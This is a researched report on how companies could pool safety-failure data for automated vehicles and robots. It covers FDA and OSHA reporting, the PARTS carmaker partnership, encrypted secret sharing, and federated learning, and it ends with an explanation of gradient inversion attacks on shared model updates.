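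A law for automated vehicles could follow the same principle. It would protect the pooled copy of the data and any analysis the pool's members wrote together, but an injured person could still demand the original logs from the company. Full immunity would be much harder to justify because it would deprive victims of evidence and weaken a company's incentive to prevent crashes.

In American healthcare, a 2005 law similarly protects reports that hospitals send to patient safety organizations, which analyze mistakes and advise their members. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals in the Medicare program worked with one. The protection seems to have helped build a substantial exchange, although many hospitals stayed out.

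#### Insurers' demands

Insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that share data, or refuse to cover those that don't. The best precedent is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates lessons from their failures. The industry's mutual insurer made membership a condition of coverage. But the operators had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, because they seldom competed for the same customers and another serious accident could have closed all their plants.

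Insurers have had less influence over robotaxis. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The study gave outsiders useful evidence about Waymo's overall safety but gave competitors no descriptions of individual failures. An insurer would also have little leverage over a company rich enough to cover its own losses.

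#### Payment for near-miss recordings

Payment can persuade a leader to join, as in the game, and it rewards companies for finding and labeling useful events. A market already exists for footage from human-driven cars. Nexar, which sells dashboard cameras, also supplies developers with recordings of collisions and near misses. The recordings can help an automated car recognize dangerous behavior by other drivers, but they cannot show how another company's automated system failed.

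In a market for robotaxi recordings, buyers could not tell what a recording was worth without seeing it, but showing it to them would give away much of the lesson. An intermediary could inspect the recording and set the price, but would also have to guard against companies that staged near misses for money, or that sold recordings of old problems while keeping the important ones secret.

#### Shared scenario libraries

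The University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI run Safety Pool, a scenario library for testing automated vehicles. Its founders wanted an exchange that gave companies an incentive to contribute. The Warwick team has also created scenarios from crash statistics and from systematic analysis of what could go wrong, so the library does not depend entirely on companies' contributions.

The project has shown that different organizations can use a common library. There is less public evidence that competitors have added their own worst failures to it, and it is hard to tell whether its tests have prevented crashes. A library built mainly from human crashes would probably not have included the Cruise failure, since few human drivers would pull over after hitting someone without first checking where the person was.

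The Cruise crash would be easy to turn into a test scenario. Another car throws a pedestrian into the vehicle's path, the vehicle hits her and stops, and it passes the test if it then stays where it is. Cruise could have written this without disclosing any code, but submitting it the morning after the crash would have revealed the dragging to everyone who read it. A safer format alone would therefore probably not have persuaded Cruise to share it.

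## Surgical and industrial robots: what public failure reports show

American law requires makers of surgical robots to report deaths, serious injuries and many malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Makers of factory and warehouse robots have no comparable duty.

### How a failure reaches MAUDE

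FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets different duties for manufacturers and hospitals.

| | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days |
| Hospital | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | To the manufacturer within 10 working days | Voluntary |

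The manufacturer's deadline shortens to five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Doctors and patients can also report voluntarily.

The last column amounts to a duty to report some near misses, which the federal crash order for cars lacks. But somebody has to recognize the malfunction first. Suppose a robotic arm twitches during an operation and the surgeon pulls it back just before it cuts an artery. Probably nobody will report the twitch if she thinks her own hand slipped. Even if she blames the robot, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone. The manufacturer must report the twitch only if it learns what happened and concludes that a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure a patient.

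Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports, according to Regulatory Focus, so MAUDE depends heavily on companies' accounts of their own products. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details and updates the database monthly. A company can file a report without admitting that its device caused the harm. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns readers not to calculate or compare rates from the reports, partly because many events go unreported and partly because, as in the federal crash file, nobody has to report how much each product is used.

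### Fourteen years of surgical-robot reports

For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues searched 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 for the names of surgical robots and their makers, and removed duplicates. Most of the reports they studied concerned the da Vinci, a robot made by Intuitive Surgical that a surgeon steers from a console. They wrote software to extract the type of operation, the malfunction and the surgical team's response from the written narratives, and checked its output by hand.

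They found 10,624 events: 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries, 8,061 malfunctions and 1,028 with another label or none. The table shows the main types of failure, and one event can appear in several rows. Another 5,092 reports described technical problems, such as broken cables, that caused none of these failures.

| Failure | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Operations finished without the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
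| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical sparks or damaged instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instruments moved, stopped or switched on or off unintentionally | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

System errors injured few patients but interrupted many operations, because the robot's safety checks stop it when they detect certain faults. Reporters filed 468 of the 536 system-error events under "Other" and 44 under "Malfunction," so a researcher who selected only "Malfunction" would have missed most of them.

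The death count includes patients whose deaths were not attributed to the robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports from before 2013. Half listed the inherent risks of surgery as the cause, and 27 listed no cause. Device malfunctions were more of a factor in injuries, playing a part in 62% of the 410 injury reports they reviewed.

The researchers needed the number of operations to calculate rates, but MAUDE does not contain it. They took it from Intuitive's annual reports and, for 2004 to 2009, measured the bars on graphs in the company's investor presentations. The total was about 1.75 million American operations, which gives roughly six reports per 1,000.

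Even with this figure, the trend is hard to interpret. Reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013. The robots probably didn't become twice as dangerous, because Intuitive changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and publicity about safety in early 2013 may have prompted more reports. The combined rate of injuries and deaths stayed near 83 per 100,000, which looks more trustworthy, though hidden reports make that figure uncertain too.

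Heart, chest, head and neck operations had nine times as many reported deaths per operation as gynecology, urology and general surgery, but they are also more complex, and their surgeons used robots less often. The data cannot show whether patients would have done better without the robot, because MAUDE does not record how comparable patients fared in conventional surgery.

It is also unclear how many malfunctions are missing from MAUDE. It contained about 0.46 malfunctions per 100 operations, while individual hospitals had published an average of 3, which suggests that MAUDE captured about one in six. But Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, combined published studies and found instrument malfunctions in only 0.4% of operations and other device malfunctions in 0.1%, which would suggest that MAUDE is nearly complete. The difference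 may come from newer robots or from how each hospital defined a malfunction.

### Newer reports and the manufacturer's own data

Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, analyzed 66,651 MAUDE reports from January 2015 to June 2025. They estimated 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations, about 30% below the combined figure in the earlier study by Alemzadeh and colleagues. However, their 15.9 million operations appear to be a worldwide total, while the earlier study counted only American ones. If failures at foreign hospitals are less likely to be reported to the FDA, the rate would fall even if the robots had not improved.

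Hsieh and Huang also found that the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, had 30 times the reported injury rate of the more common X and Xi models. The gap is too large to ignore, but a new model may be used for different operations, and its problems may be reported more diligently. The researchers call for registries that follow patients from the start, which could test these explanations.

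Intuitive itself has much better data. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, described a study of all 1,835,192 operations with the X and Xi in 2022, based on the company's database. The robot generated at least one alert in 2.45% of them, or about 45,000. Surgical teams abandoned 0.07% of operations and switched to another technique in 0.05%.

| Per 100,000 operations | MAUDE, 2015 to mid-2025 | Intuitive's data, 2022 |
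|---|---|---|
| Switched to another technique | 21.8 | About 50 |
| Abandoned | 2.1 | About 70 |

The two sources cover different years and models, and some teams may have abandoned operations for reasons unrelated to the robot. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold suggests that many abandoned operations are never reported to MAUDE. Teams may find a fault before the first incision and send the patient home unharmed, a near miss that someone could easily decide not to report. The robot records an alert whether or not anyone thinks it important, and the company knows how many operations went smoothly. Outsiders can calculate failure rates only when the company gives them access to these data.

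Without that access, comparing products by their report counts tells us little. Becker's Spine Review's *Spine robots' hidden costs* describes a 2026 study that found 812 FDA reports for one spine robot and 534 for another, but these counts don't show which is safer. The study's description of the failures is more useful. Two-thirds of the complications involved precision, and surgeons abandoned the robot in about a third of cases. Rowe and Rowe's *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (2026) found just 140 reports on five joint-replacement robots in more than 13 years. The two most-reported robots had 46 and 45 reports, but their rates per operation would be very different if one had done ten times as many operations.

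### AI faults that don't look like malfunctions

MAUDE works less well for devices whose main output is a judgment. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI-enabled devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Most involved a blood-glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes, and Babic and colleagues note that the makers of these two devices may be more conscientious about reporting.

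A program that reads scans slightly less accurately for one group of patients may otherwise run normally, and a doctor who sees a single wrong answer cannot tell that it is part of a pattern. Babic and colleagues argue that such faults fit poorly into the FDA's idea of a malfunction. To find them, an investigator would need to know where and on whom the device was used, but all 943 reports lacked the location of the event.

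A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and European safety notices for 903 devices and found nothing on 826 of them. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and about half of those recalled (22) had no report or notice in either source.

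A surge in reports is also ambiguous. A Reuters investigation, republished as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, examined a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports in the three years or so before the maker added AI, and at least 100 afterward. The increase may be due to the AI, wider use or a longer period of observation. The reports justify an investigation, which could start by counting operations before and after the change.

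### The reports that the public could not see

For two decades the FDA also kept millions of reports out of MAUDE. In the 1990s about 15 people reviewed thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. FDA's *Summary Reporting Approval for Adverse Events* (1997) let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead of individual reports, reasoning that this would not harm the agency's ability to monitor problems. Larry Kessler, a former official who helped design the program, said reviewers could then look for new problems or sudden increases in known ones.

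Summarizing repetitive reports was sensible, but the summaries went into a database that only the FDA could read. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* describes how the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski saw a surgical stapler lock up while he was helping to remove an appendix. He searched MAUDE and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000.

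KFF's reporters uncovered the program through scattered references in public records and months of questions to the FDA, and published their findings in March 2019. Even Robert Califf, who was the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of it. That June the FDA released the hidden reports. KFF counted 5.7 million of them, while ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* gives the total as more than 6 million.

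Surgical robots had a separate exemption. In 2013 Marty Makary of Johns Hopkins criticized how few da Vinci injuries appeared in MAUDE. Within months, the FDA allowed the manufacturer to file one public report for about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits and send the agency the details in a spreadsheet. Alemzadeh, whose study had found 1,391 injuries, told KFF she had not known of the exemption. If the lawsuits concerned different patients, the number of reported injuries was actually about twice as high, though some allegations may have been unfounded or already in MAUDE.

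Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, announced the end of the summary program in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. Its replacement, which began in 2018, still allows quarterly summaries of malfunctions, but companies must report deaths and serious injuries individually. The FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* requires a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and problem, including the number of events. The FDA publishes these summaries in MAUDE, where one row may stand for hundreds of malfunctions, so researchers now have to add up the event numbers.

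The FDA can still grant other exemptions, so a search of the public file may miss some details. In March 2026, Makary, by then FDA commissioner, announced that a new FDA system would replace MAUDE by the end of May. It should make reports easier to find, but the announcement included nothing about collecting the number of procedures.

### Robots at work and at home

In American factories and warehouses, employers must report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. Most employers must also keep a log of injuries that need more than first aid. Large workplaces in certain industries, including warehousing, send OSHA their logs each year.

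None of these rules requires a report to include the robot's model or software version. Suppose the same software fault sends ten workers at ten companies to hospital with broken feet. Each employer would report one accident, and OSHA might never connect them. The manufacturer would not have to report any of them to OSHA, even if its engineers had recognized the pattern.

Researchers have to search the written descriptions for robots. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Larry Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths found this way. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) reports 77 accidents found in OSHA's severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022, which omit states with their own safety agencies, such as California. Employers record staff hours, so analysts can compare injury rates between warehouses. But employers don't have to report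 how many robots they use or for how long, so nobody can calculate injuries per robot-hour.

Most near misses are not reported outside the company. If a warehouse robot's scanner stops it just short of a worker's foot, the employer does not have to report it to OSHA. Britain requires employers to report certain "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of lifting equipment, even when nobody is hurt, but it has no general category for robots. Robotics laboratories have pooled recordings to train shared models, but no similar collection of their robots' failures is widely used.

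Newer rules would do more to improve the evidence than to get companies to share it. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It covers safe design and installation but not how companies should tell competitors about failures. From January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require certain software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. Authorities can request the data to check that a machine complies, but the regulation does not create a common database.

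Near misses are harder to define for humanoid robots. A robotic arm bolted to the floor can usually stop when it has a fault, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, perhaps onto someone. A useful record would include falls and emergency stops, along with hours of operation and whether a person was within reach. Many of these events would be harmless, but engineers could see which ones kept recurring.

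In a 2025 lawsuit, Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, alleged that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure disputed his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If the event happened as he described, it showed that the robot could seriously injure someone, but the company had no duty to report it to OSHA because nobody was hurt.

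Robots sold for home use come under consumer-product law, which is stricter in one respect. An American manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if no one has been injured. The commission must generally keep these reports confidential unless it takes action or the company agrees to publication, so another company whose humanoid has the same fault might not hear of it until a recall.

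## Joint statistics through a trusted third party or through encryption

Companies often have data about their products that isn't public, such as how many surgical robots raised an alert during operations. Companies that won't publish this data can still calculate joint statistics from it. American carmakers do this through a trusted third party, and some companies have used encrypted computation to study cyberattacks.

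### The carmakers' partnership

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) began in 2018. It is modeled on ASIAS, the airlines' data program, and MITRE operates both. NHTSA's *PARTS* lists 13 carmakers that have contributed data: Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Kia, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Nissan, Stellantis, Subaru, Tesla, Toyota and Volkswagen. Together they account for about 90% of new US vehicle sales. Tesla's presence is a little surprising, given how much it has redacted from its federal crash reports. Waymo and Zoox are not on the list.

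| | Supplies | Gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Each carmaker | The safety equipment, build date and sale date of each car, plus staff time | Combined results, and a private comparison of its own cars with the average |
| NHTSA | Police crash reports from 17 states (Michigan sends its own) | Combined results only |

MITRE links the two sets of records by vehicle identification number. It can then see whether a car in a police report was built with a feature such as *automatic emergency braking* (AEB), which brakes when it detects an imminent collision with a vehicle ahead.

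According to MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety*, the government never sees an individual carmaker's data or the private comparison each carmaker receives. A carmaker can therefore learn that its brakes work worse than average without telling the agency that could order a recall. This makes joining less risky for companies, but the regulator may never hear about a weak system.

Carmakers can leave at any time and pay no fee because the Department of Transportation covers the costs. NHTSA and each carmaker have one vote, and the partnership acts only if all agree, so one company could block a study that might embarrass it.

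### What the carmakers learned

PARTS has published two large studies of whether driver assistance prevents crashes. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, describes the 2022 study. The later study is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025).

| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
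|---|---|---|
| Carmakers that supplied data | 8 | 9 |
| Vehicles | 47 million | 98 million |
| States | 13 | 16 |
| Police-reported crashes | 12 million | 21.2 million |
| Crash-involved vehicles matched to equipment data | 2.4 million | 7.7 million |
| Reduction in rear-end crashes with AEB | 49% | 49% |
| Reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists with pedestrian AEB | None detected | 9% |
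| Reduction in single-vehicle road departures with lane warning and lane keeping | 8% | 5% |

Neither study had reliable mileage, so the researchers estimated exposure from the crash reports themselves. They counted how often other vehicles ran into the back of each group of cars. AEB looks forward and should have little effect on that number, so a group with more of these crashes has probably spent more time in traffic. These are the counts from the 2025 study:

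| | Car hit the vehicle ahead | Another vehicle hit the car from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio is 58% lower for cars with AEB, but those cars are also newer, and newer cars tend to have fewer crashes anyway. After adjusting for model year, driver age, weather, speed limit and other factors, the researchers estimated that AEB reduced these crashes by 49% (95% confidence interval: 48% to 50%).

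This method would exaggerate the benefit if AEB made cars stop so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often. If AEB increased such impacts by 5%, the true reduction would be about 46%. A later PARTS study, which used vehicle-specific mileage and data the cars sent, found a 50% reduction, according to NHTSA. That is close to the 48% from the crash-based method, so any exaggeration is probably small.

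AEB also seems to have improved. The estimated reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. The newer estimate is less certain because few recent cars lack AEB, so researchers had little to compare the equipped cars with. They had to assume that the general trend in crashes across model years 2015 to 2019 continued.

Pooling made the biggest difference for pedestrians and cyclists. The 2022 study detected no benefit from pedestrian AEB, while the 2025 study found a 9% reduction, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. A carmaker with a ninth of the data would have had a margin three times as large, about 17 points, which is too wide to distinguish a 9% reduction from none.

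The studies also found that AEB worked less well in some conditions. In the 2022 study it prevented 50% of rear-end crashes on straight roads but 34% on curves. In the 2025 study it was less effective on heavier vehicles and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck. These results could help an engineer decide what to test next, but they don't explain why a car failed to brake for a motorcycle.

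### Police reports and near misses

Police reports limit what these studies can show. Many minor crashes never reach the police, and each state records crashes in its own way. The reports often lack a car's actual speed or the condition of the lane markings. When two cars sideswipe each other, the data don't reliably show which one left its lane, so PARTS excluded those crashes from its analysis of lane keeping.

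The reports also don't show whether a safety system was switched on. Aukema and colleagues cite evidence that drivers may turn lane-keeping systems off half the time. If so, and if drivers who leave them on face similar risks, the 5% reduction in the 2025 study would mean a reduction of about 10% when the system is on.

PARTS has more recently studied injuries. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers model years 2015 to 2023, and NHTSA gives the main result as a 55% reduction in rear-end crashes with at least a moderate injury. The partnership's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) examines how performance varies with drivers, roads and surroundings.

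All of this concerns driver assistance. An earlier version of NHTSA's *PARTS* said the partnership would "one day" study automated driving systems too, but the current version mentions only "emerging safety technologies." The partnership's published research plans include neither near misses nor logs from automated driving.

PARTS plans to use data sent by cars to find out whether a driver-assistance system was on, or had activated, at the time of a crash. It could also use the data to find near misses in which automatic emergency braking stopped a car just in time, but it would need every member's consent to collect the data for that purpose.

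PARTS has shown that competing carmakers will pool fairly harmless data through a third party. So far they have mainly supplied lists of equipment, much of which a buyer could find in a brochure, while the police have supplied the crash records. Persuading carmakers to hand over logs of their own systems' failures would be much harder, and they might well refuse.

### Adding secret numbers

Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that companies often refused to share their losses from cyberattacks because an intermediary could suffer a breach or disclose the data by accident. *Secret sharing* lets firms calculate a total without revealing their individual numbers to anyone.

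Suppose three robotaxi firms want to know how often their cars have mistaken a certain kind of trailer for open road. Firm A has 4 cases, B has 7 and C has 2. They agree to count on a dial numbered 0 to 99, where 0 follows 99, so 104 becomes 4. Each firm splits its count into three parts, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to its count on the dial. It then keeps one part and sends one to each of the other firms.

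| | True count | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 4 | 61 | 25 | 18 |
| Firm B | 7 | 90 | 33 | 84 |
| Firm C | 2 | 12 | 47 | 43 |
| Sum on the dial | 13 | 63 | 5 | 45 |

Each firm adds the parts it holds and announces only the result. The announced numbers are 63, 5 and 45. They add up to 113, which is 13 on the dial, the correct total.

B has seen one part of A's count, the 25, but A's count could still be anything from 0 to 99, depending on the two parts B hasn't seen. The dial is needed because, if firms split their counts into ordinary positive numbers, a part of 25 would reveal that A had at least 25 cases. Real systems use a far larger dial so that the total can't pass the top and start again from 0.

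The firms could do the same with their mileage and then divide total cases by total miles to get a joint rate. But the method works only if every firm finishes. If C refuses to announce its 45, A and B learn nothing about the total.

### SCRAM

Researchers at MIT built a platform for calculations of this kind called SCRAM, or Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (Vaikuntanathan, Weitzner and colleagues, 2020, *SCRAM*). Each company fills in the same spreadsheet and encrypts it. The software adds up the matching cells while they are still encrypted, and it can decrypt the sums only with the participants' authorization.

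Dividing a sum by the number of companies gives an average. Sums can also show how many losses fell into each range if each company enters a 1 in the cell for the range that contains its loss and a 0 in the other cells.

The 2020 trial examined how widely large companies had adopted 171 recommended security measures, and which failures had cost them the most money. Security Magazine's *MIT launches SCRAM, a tool to help enterprise security prioritize investments* (2020) reports seven participating companies, with average revenue of $24 billion, but *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, reports six. Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020) lists seven companies in the study but only six in the adoption figures. It also reports 49 incidents.

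MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments* reports that three kinds of failure, including failures to prevent malware attacks, each caused total losses of over $1 million. Vumetric's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* (2020) adds that attackers caused high losses through network ports that all the companies said they blocked. Either the blocks didn't work properly or some companies had overstated their defenses, but the researchers could not look at individual answers to find out which.

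Many of the companies the researchers invited wanted to see the first results before contributing. Encryption had made sharing data less risky, but companies still had reason to let others go first.

Reynolds and colleagues later ran SCRAM with 25 firms from a single industry. The firms rated themselves on 22 security measures and reported every incident between January 2021 and June 2023 that had cost more than $5,000. They reported only four, with total losses of $580,000. That works out to 0.064 incidents per firm per year at an average of $145,000 each, or an expected annual loss of $9,280 per firm.

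Four incidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The firms had expected much larger losses, and several suspected that the sample was biased. Companies willing to spend time on such a project probably have better security than most.

*Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*, by Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, describes another project that used a secure computation platform to collect data from 83 local governments. The method has therefore worked with many more participants than the original handful of companies.

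### What a total gives away

Encryption protects the numbers that go into a calculation, but the result can still reveal them. If only firms A and B had taken part in the trailer count, the total would have been 11, and A could have subtracted its own 4 to learn that B had 7.

With three firms, A learns only that B and C had 9 cases between them. But if A and C share their counts, they can subtract 4 and 2 from 13 and get B's 7. In a larger group, all the other firms would have to collude to work out one firm's count exactly. Sometimes a single firm can learn a lot on its own. If the total had been 4, A would have known that neither B nor C had ever had the problem.

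A trusted third party that published the same total would reveal just as much. PARTS requires each result to include data from at least three carmakers, the fewest that prevent one carmaker from finding another's figure by subtracting its own. The minivan group in its 2022 study contained only the Honda Odyssey, the Chrysler Pacifica and the Toyota Sienna. If MITRE had released a total crash count for that group, Honda and Toyota could have worked out Chrysler's by combining their own counts.

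A change in membership can also reveal a single firm's count. If a fourth firm joins the trailer count and the total rises from 13 to 16 while the other firms' counts stay the same, the new firm must have 3 cases.

Even 25 participants may be too few to hide individual figures if most of them have nothing to report. In the single-industry SCRAM study, only three firms reported losses. The paper gives their total as $580,000 and says that two lost between $50,000 and $500,000 each and the third lost between $5,000 and $50,000. Reynolds and colleagues themselves used subtraction to estimate the largest loss at about $450,000.

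A participant could infer more. Suppose one of the two firms in the upper range had lost $230,000. It could subtract that from the total, allow for the smallest loss, and conclude that the other had lost between $300,000 and $345,000. Firms most need pooled data on rare events, but those events are also the hardest to hide in a pool.

The organizer can withhold totals that come from too few firms, or add random noise to them. Hiding whether a firm had no cases or ten would require noise of roughly ten cases, which would obscure a total of 13 but make no visible difference to a study of two million crashes.

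Robotaxi companies would find it especially hard to keep their individual records private by reporting only a combined total. Waymo would probably contribute most of the data, so outsiders could treat the industry's crash rate as roughly Waymo's, and Waymo could subtract its own figures to see the combined record of its smaller rivals.

### False and mistaken entries

Suppose B enters 0 in the trailer count instead of the correct 7. The total is then 6, so A and C think the problem is less common than it is. B can add its 7 back to get the true total, so it learns as much as an honest participant would while hiding its own failures.

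Mistakes can do as much damage. If one company enters a loss in dollars and the others use thousands of dollars, the total is meaningless. SCRAM verifies a checksum before accepting a file, which can catch corrupted data but not a wrong number that looks plausible. Cryptographers can also require proof that an entry lies within a permitted range. That would stop a firm from entering minus 50, but not from entering a false zero.

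MITRE can inspect the records it receives. It worked with each carmaker to translate brand names for safety features into standard definitions, and ran quality checks on the results. More importantly, the police report the crashes, not the carmakers, so a company cannot improve its record by leaving some out. It could still misstate which cars had automatic emergency braking, but anyone could check that against the cars.

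This safeguard would not work for most near misses, because the company often has the only record of them. Even a third party that checked the original logs could miss an event the company had deleted.

### Comparing the two routes

| | Trusted third party | Encrypted calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Firms must trust one body with their raw data | Firms must trust the software, and trust each other not to collude |
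| Cost | Secure storage, analysts and legal agreements | Specialist software, and agreement on exact definitions in advance |
| New questions | Analysts can return to the same records | Firms usually have to take part in another round |
| Checking data | Analysts can inspect, correct and match records | Analysts see only the totals |

The two routes differ most in how easily researchers can follow up a surprising result. When PARTS wanted to know whether a car's weight affected its braking, MITRE could add weights to the records it already had and fill in missing values from another source. Reynolds and colleagues wanted to know how much better security reduces losses, but could not see which firms had both weak defenses and large losses. They drew a curve through three points and had to choose the security scores for two of them by judgment.

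Encrypted calculation can do more than addition, and Reynolds and colleagues mention an Estonian project that used it to link private data sets. But researchers must program such an analysis without seeing the errors and odd formats in the data. MITRE and the carmakers had to do considerable work to sort out such problems even though they could see the records.

Encryption is most attractive for very sensitive data. Stealing every company's near-miss recordings would expose their trade secrets and their passengers' movements, whereas MITRE's equipment lists would be of little value to a thief. Unfortunately, near-miss recordings are also the data that someone most needs to inspect, because a count alone cannot show what went wrong.

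An encrypted count also requires every participant to know what is being counted. Firm A cannot ask B and C how often their cars have misread a certain trailer without telling them that the trailer is a problem. A third party with everyone's logs could search for such cases without revealing who had asked. But if the aim is to prevent crashes, A's question may be more useful to B and C than the total, because they could immediately test their own cars against the trailer.

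## What model updates reveal when fleets train together

Robotaxi firms can use an encrypted count to find out how often their cars misread a certain trailer. To teach the cars to recognize it, the firms could train a shared model by federated learning, in which each firm sends model updates instead of recordings. How much an attacker can reconstruct from those updates depends on the model and on how the firms train it.

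### One round of training

Suppose three fleets want a detector that spots road hazards, such as overturned trucks, in camera images. They agree on the model's design, on how to label the images and on who will run the central server. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends each fleet the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights.
2. Each fleet trains its copy on its own labeled images. The training software nudges the weights in whatever direction would have made the copy's answers more accurate.
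3. Each fleet sends the server its update, which is the total change in every weight.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

The average usually gives more influence to fleets with more images:

new weights = old weights + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + n₃Δ₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here Δ₁ is the first fleet's update and n₁ is its number of images. If the fleets have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, and their training changes one weight by 0.02, 0.05 and −0.10, the server raises that weight by 0.017.

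*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) calls this method, federated averaging, the most widely used. In a simpler version called FedSGD, each fleet sends a single update calculated from one batch of images. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that fleets can also agree to count equally regardless of size. Weighting matters for rare failures. If only the smallest fleet has encountered an overturned truck, its update counts for a tenth of the average in the example above, but would count for a third with equal weights.

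Competing vehicle or robot makers do not seem to train shared models this way yet, at least not publicly. Most of the working examples in netidee's *Federated Learning and privacy in practice* (2026), a researcher's blog post, are medical, and the post describes wider use as difficult. The closest work on incident data is also in healthcare. Staff of the Swiss, American and Danish regulators have used synthetic data to test a federated tool for assessing reports of serious medical device incidents. AI Sweden's *Från fritext till patientsäkerhet* (2026), from the country's national center for applied AI, lists federated training as an option for Swedish regions that want to analyze their healthcare incident reports together.

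### Working backward from an update

The server's operator has the model and each fleet's update. To attempt gradient inversion, the operator starts with an image of random noise and calculates the update that this image would have produced. The operator then alters the pixels to make that update more like the real one, and repeats this thousands of times. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write the search as

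x̂ = the x′ that minimizes ‖∇L(w, x′) − g‖²

where g is the update the attacker saw and ∇L(w, x′) is the update that the guess x′ would produce in a model with weights w. The search fails if many different images would produce nearly the same update, or if the mismatch gives no hint about which way to change the pixels.

With some models, an attacker can calculate the data exactly instead of searching for it. In a *fully connected* layer, every neuron has a separate weight for each input number, plus a constant called a bias. A common type of neuron stays inactive unless its weighted sum is positive, and a record that leaves it inactive does not affect its part of the update. If only one record in a batch activates a neuron, the changes in the neuron's weights equal that record multiplied by the change in its bias, so the attacker can recover the record by dividing the weight changes by the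 bias change.

Suppose a fleet trains a model on records of two near misses, each listing the car's speed, its distance from an obstacle and how hard it braked. Only the first record activates neuron 1, and both records activate neuron 2.

| | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Braking (m/s²) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update for neuron 1 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 |
| First record (divide by 0.5) | 12 | 20 | 6 | |
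| Update for neuron 2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| First record's share of it | 2.4 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Remainder | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second record (divide by 0.3) | 8 | 5 | 2 | |

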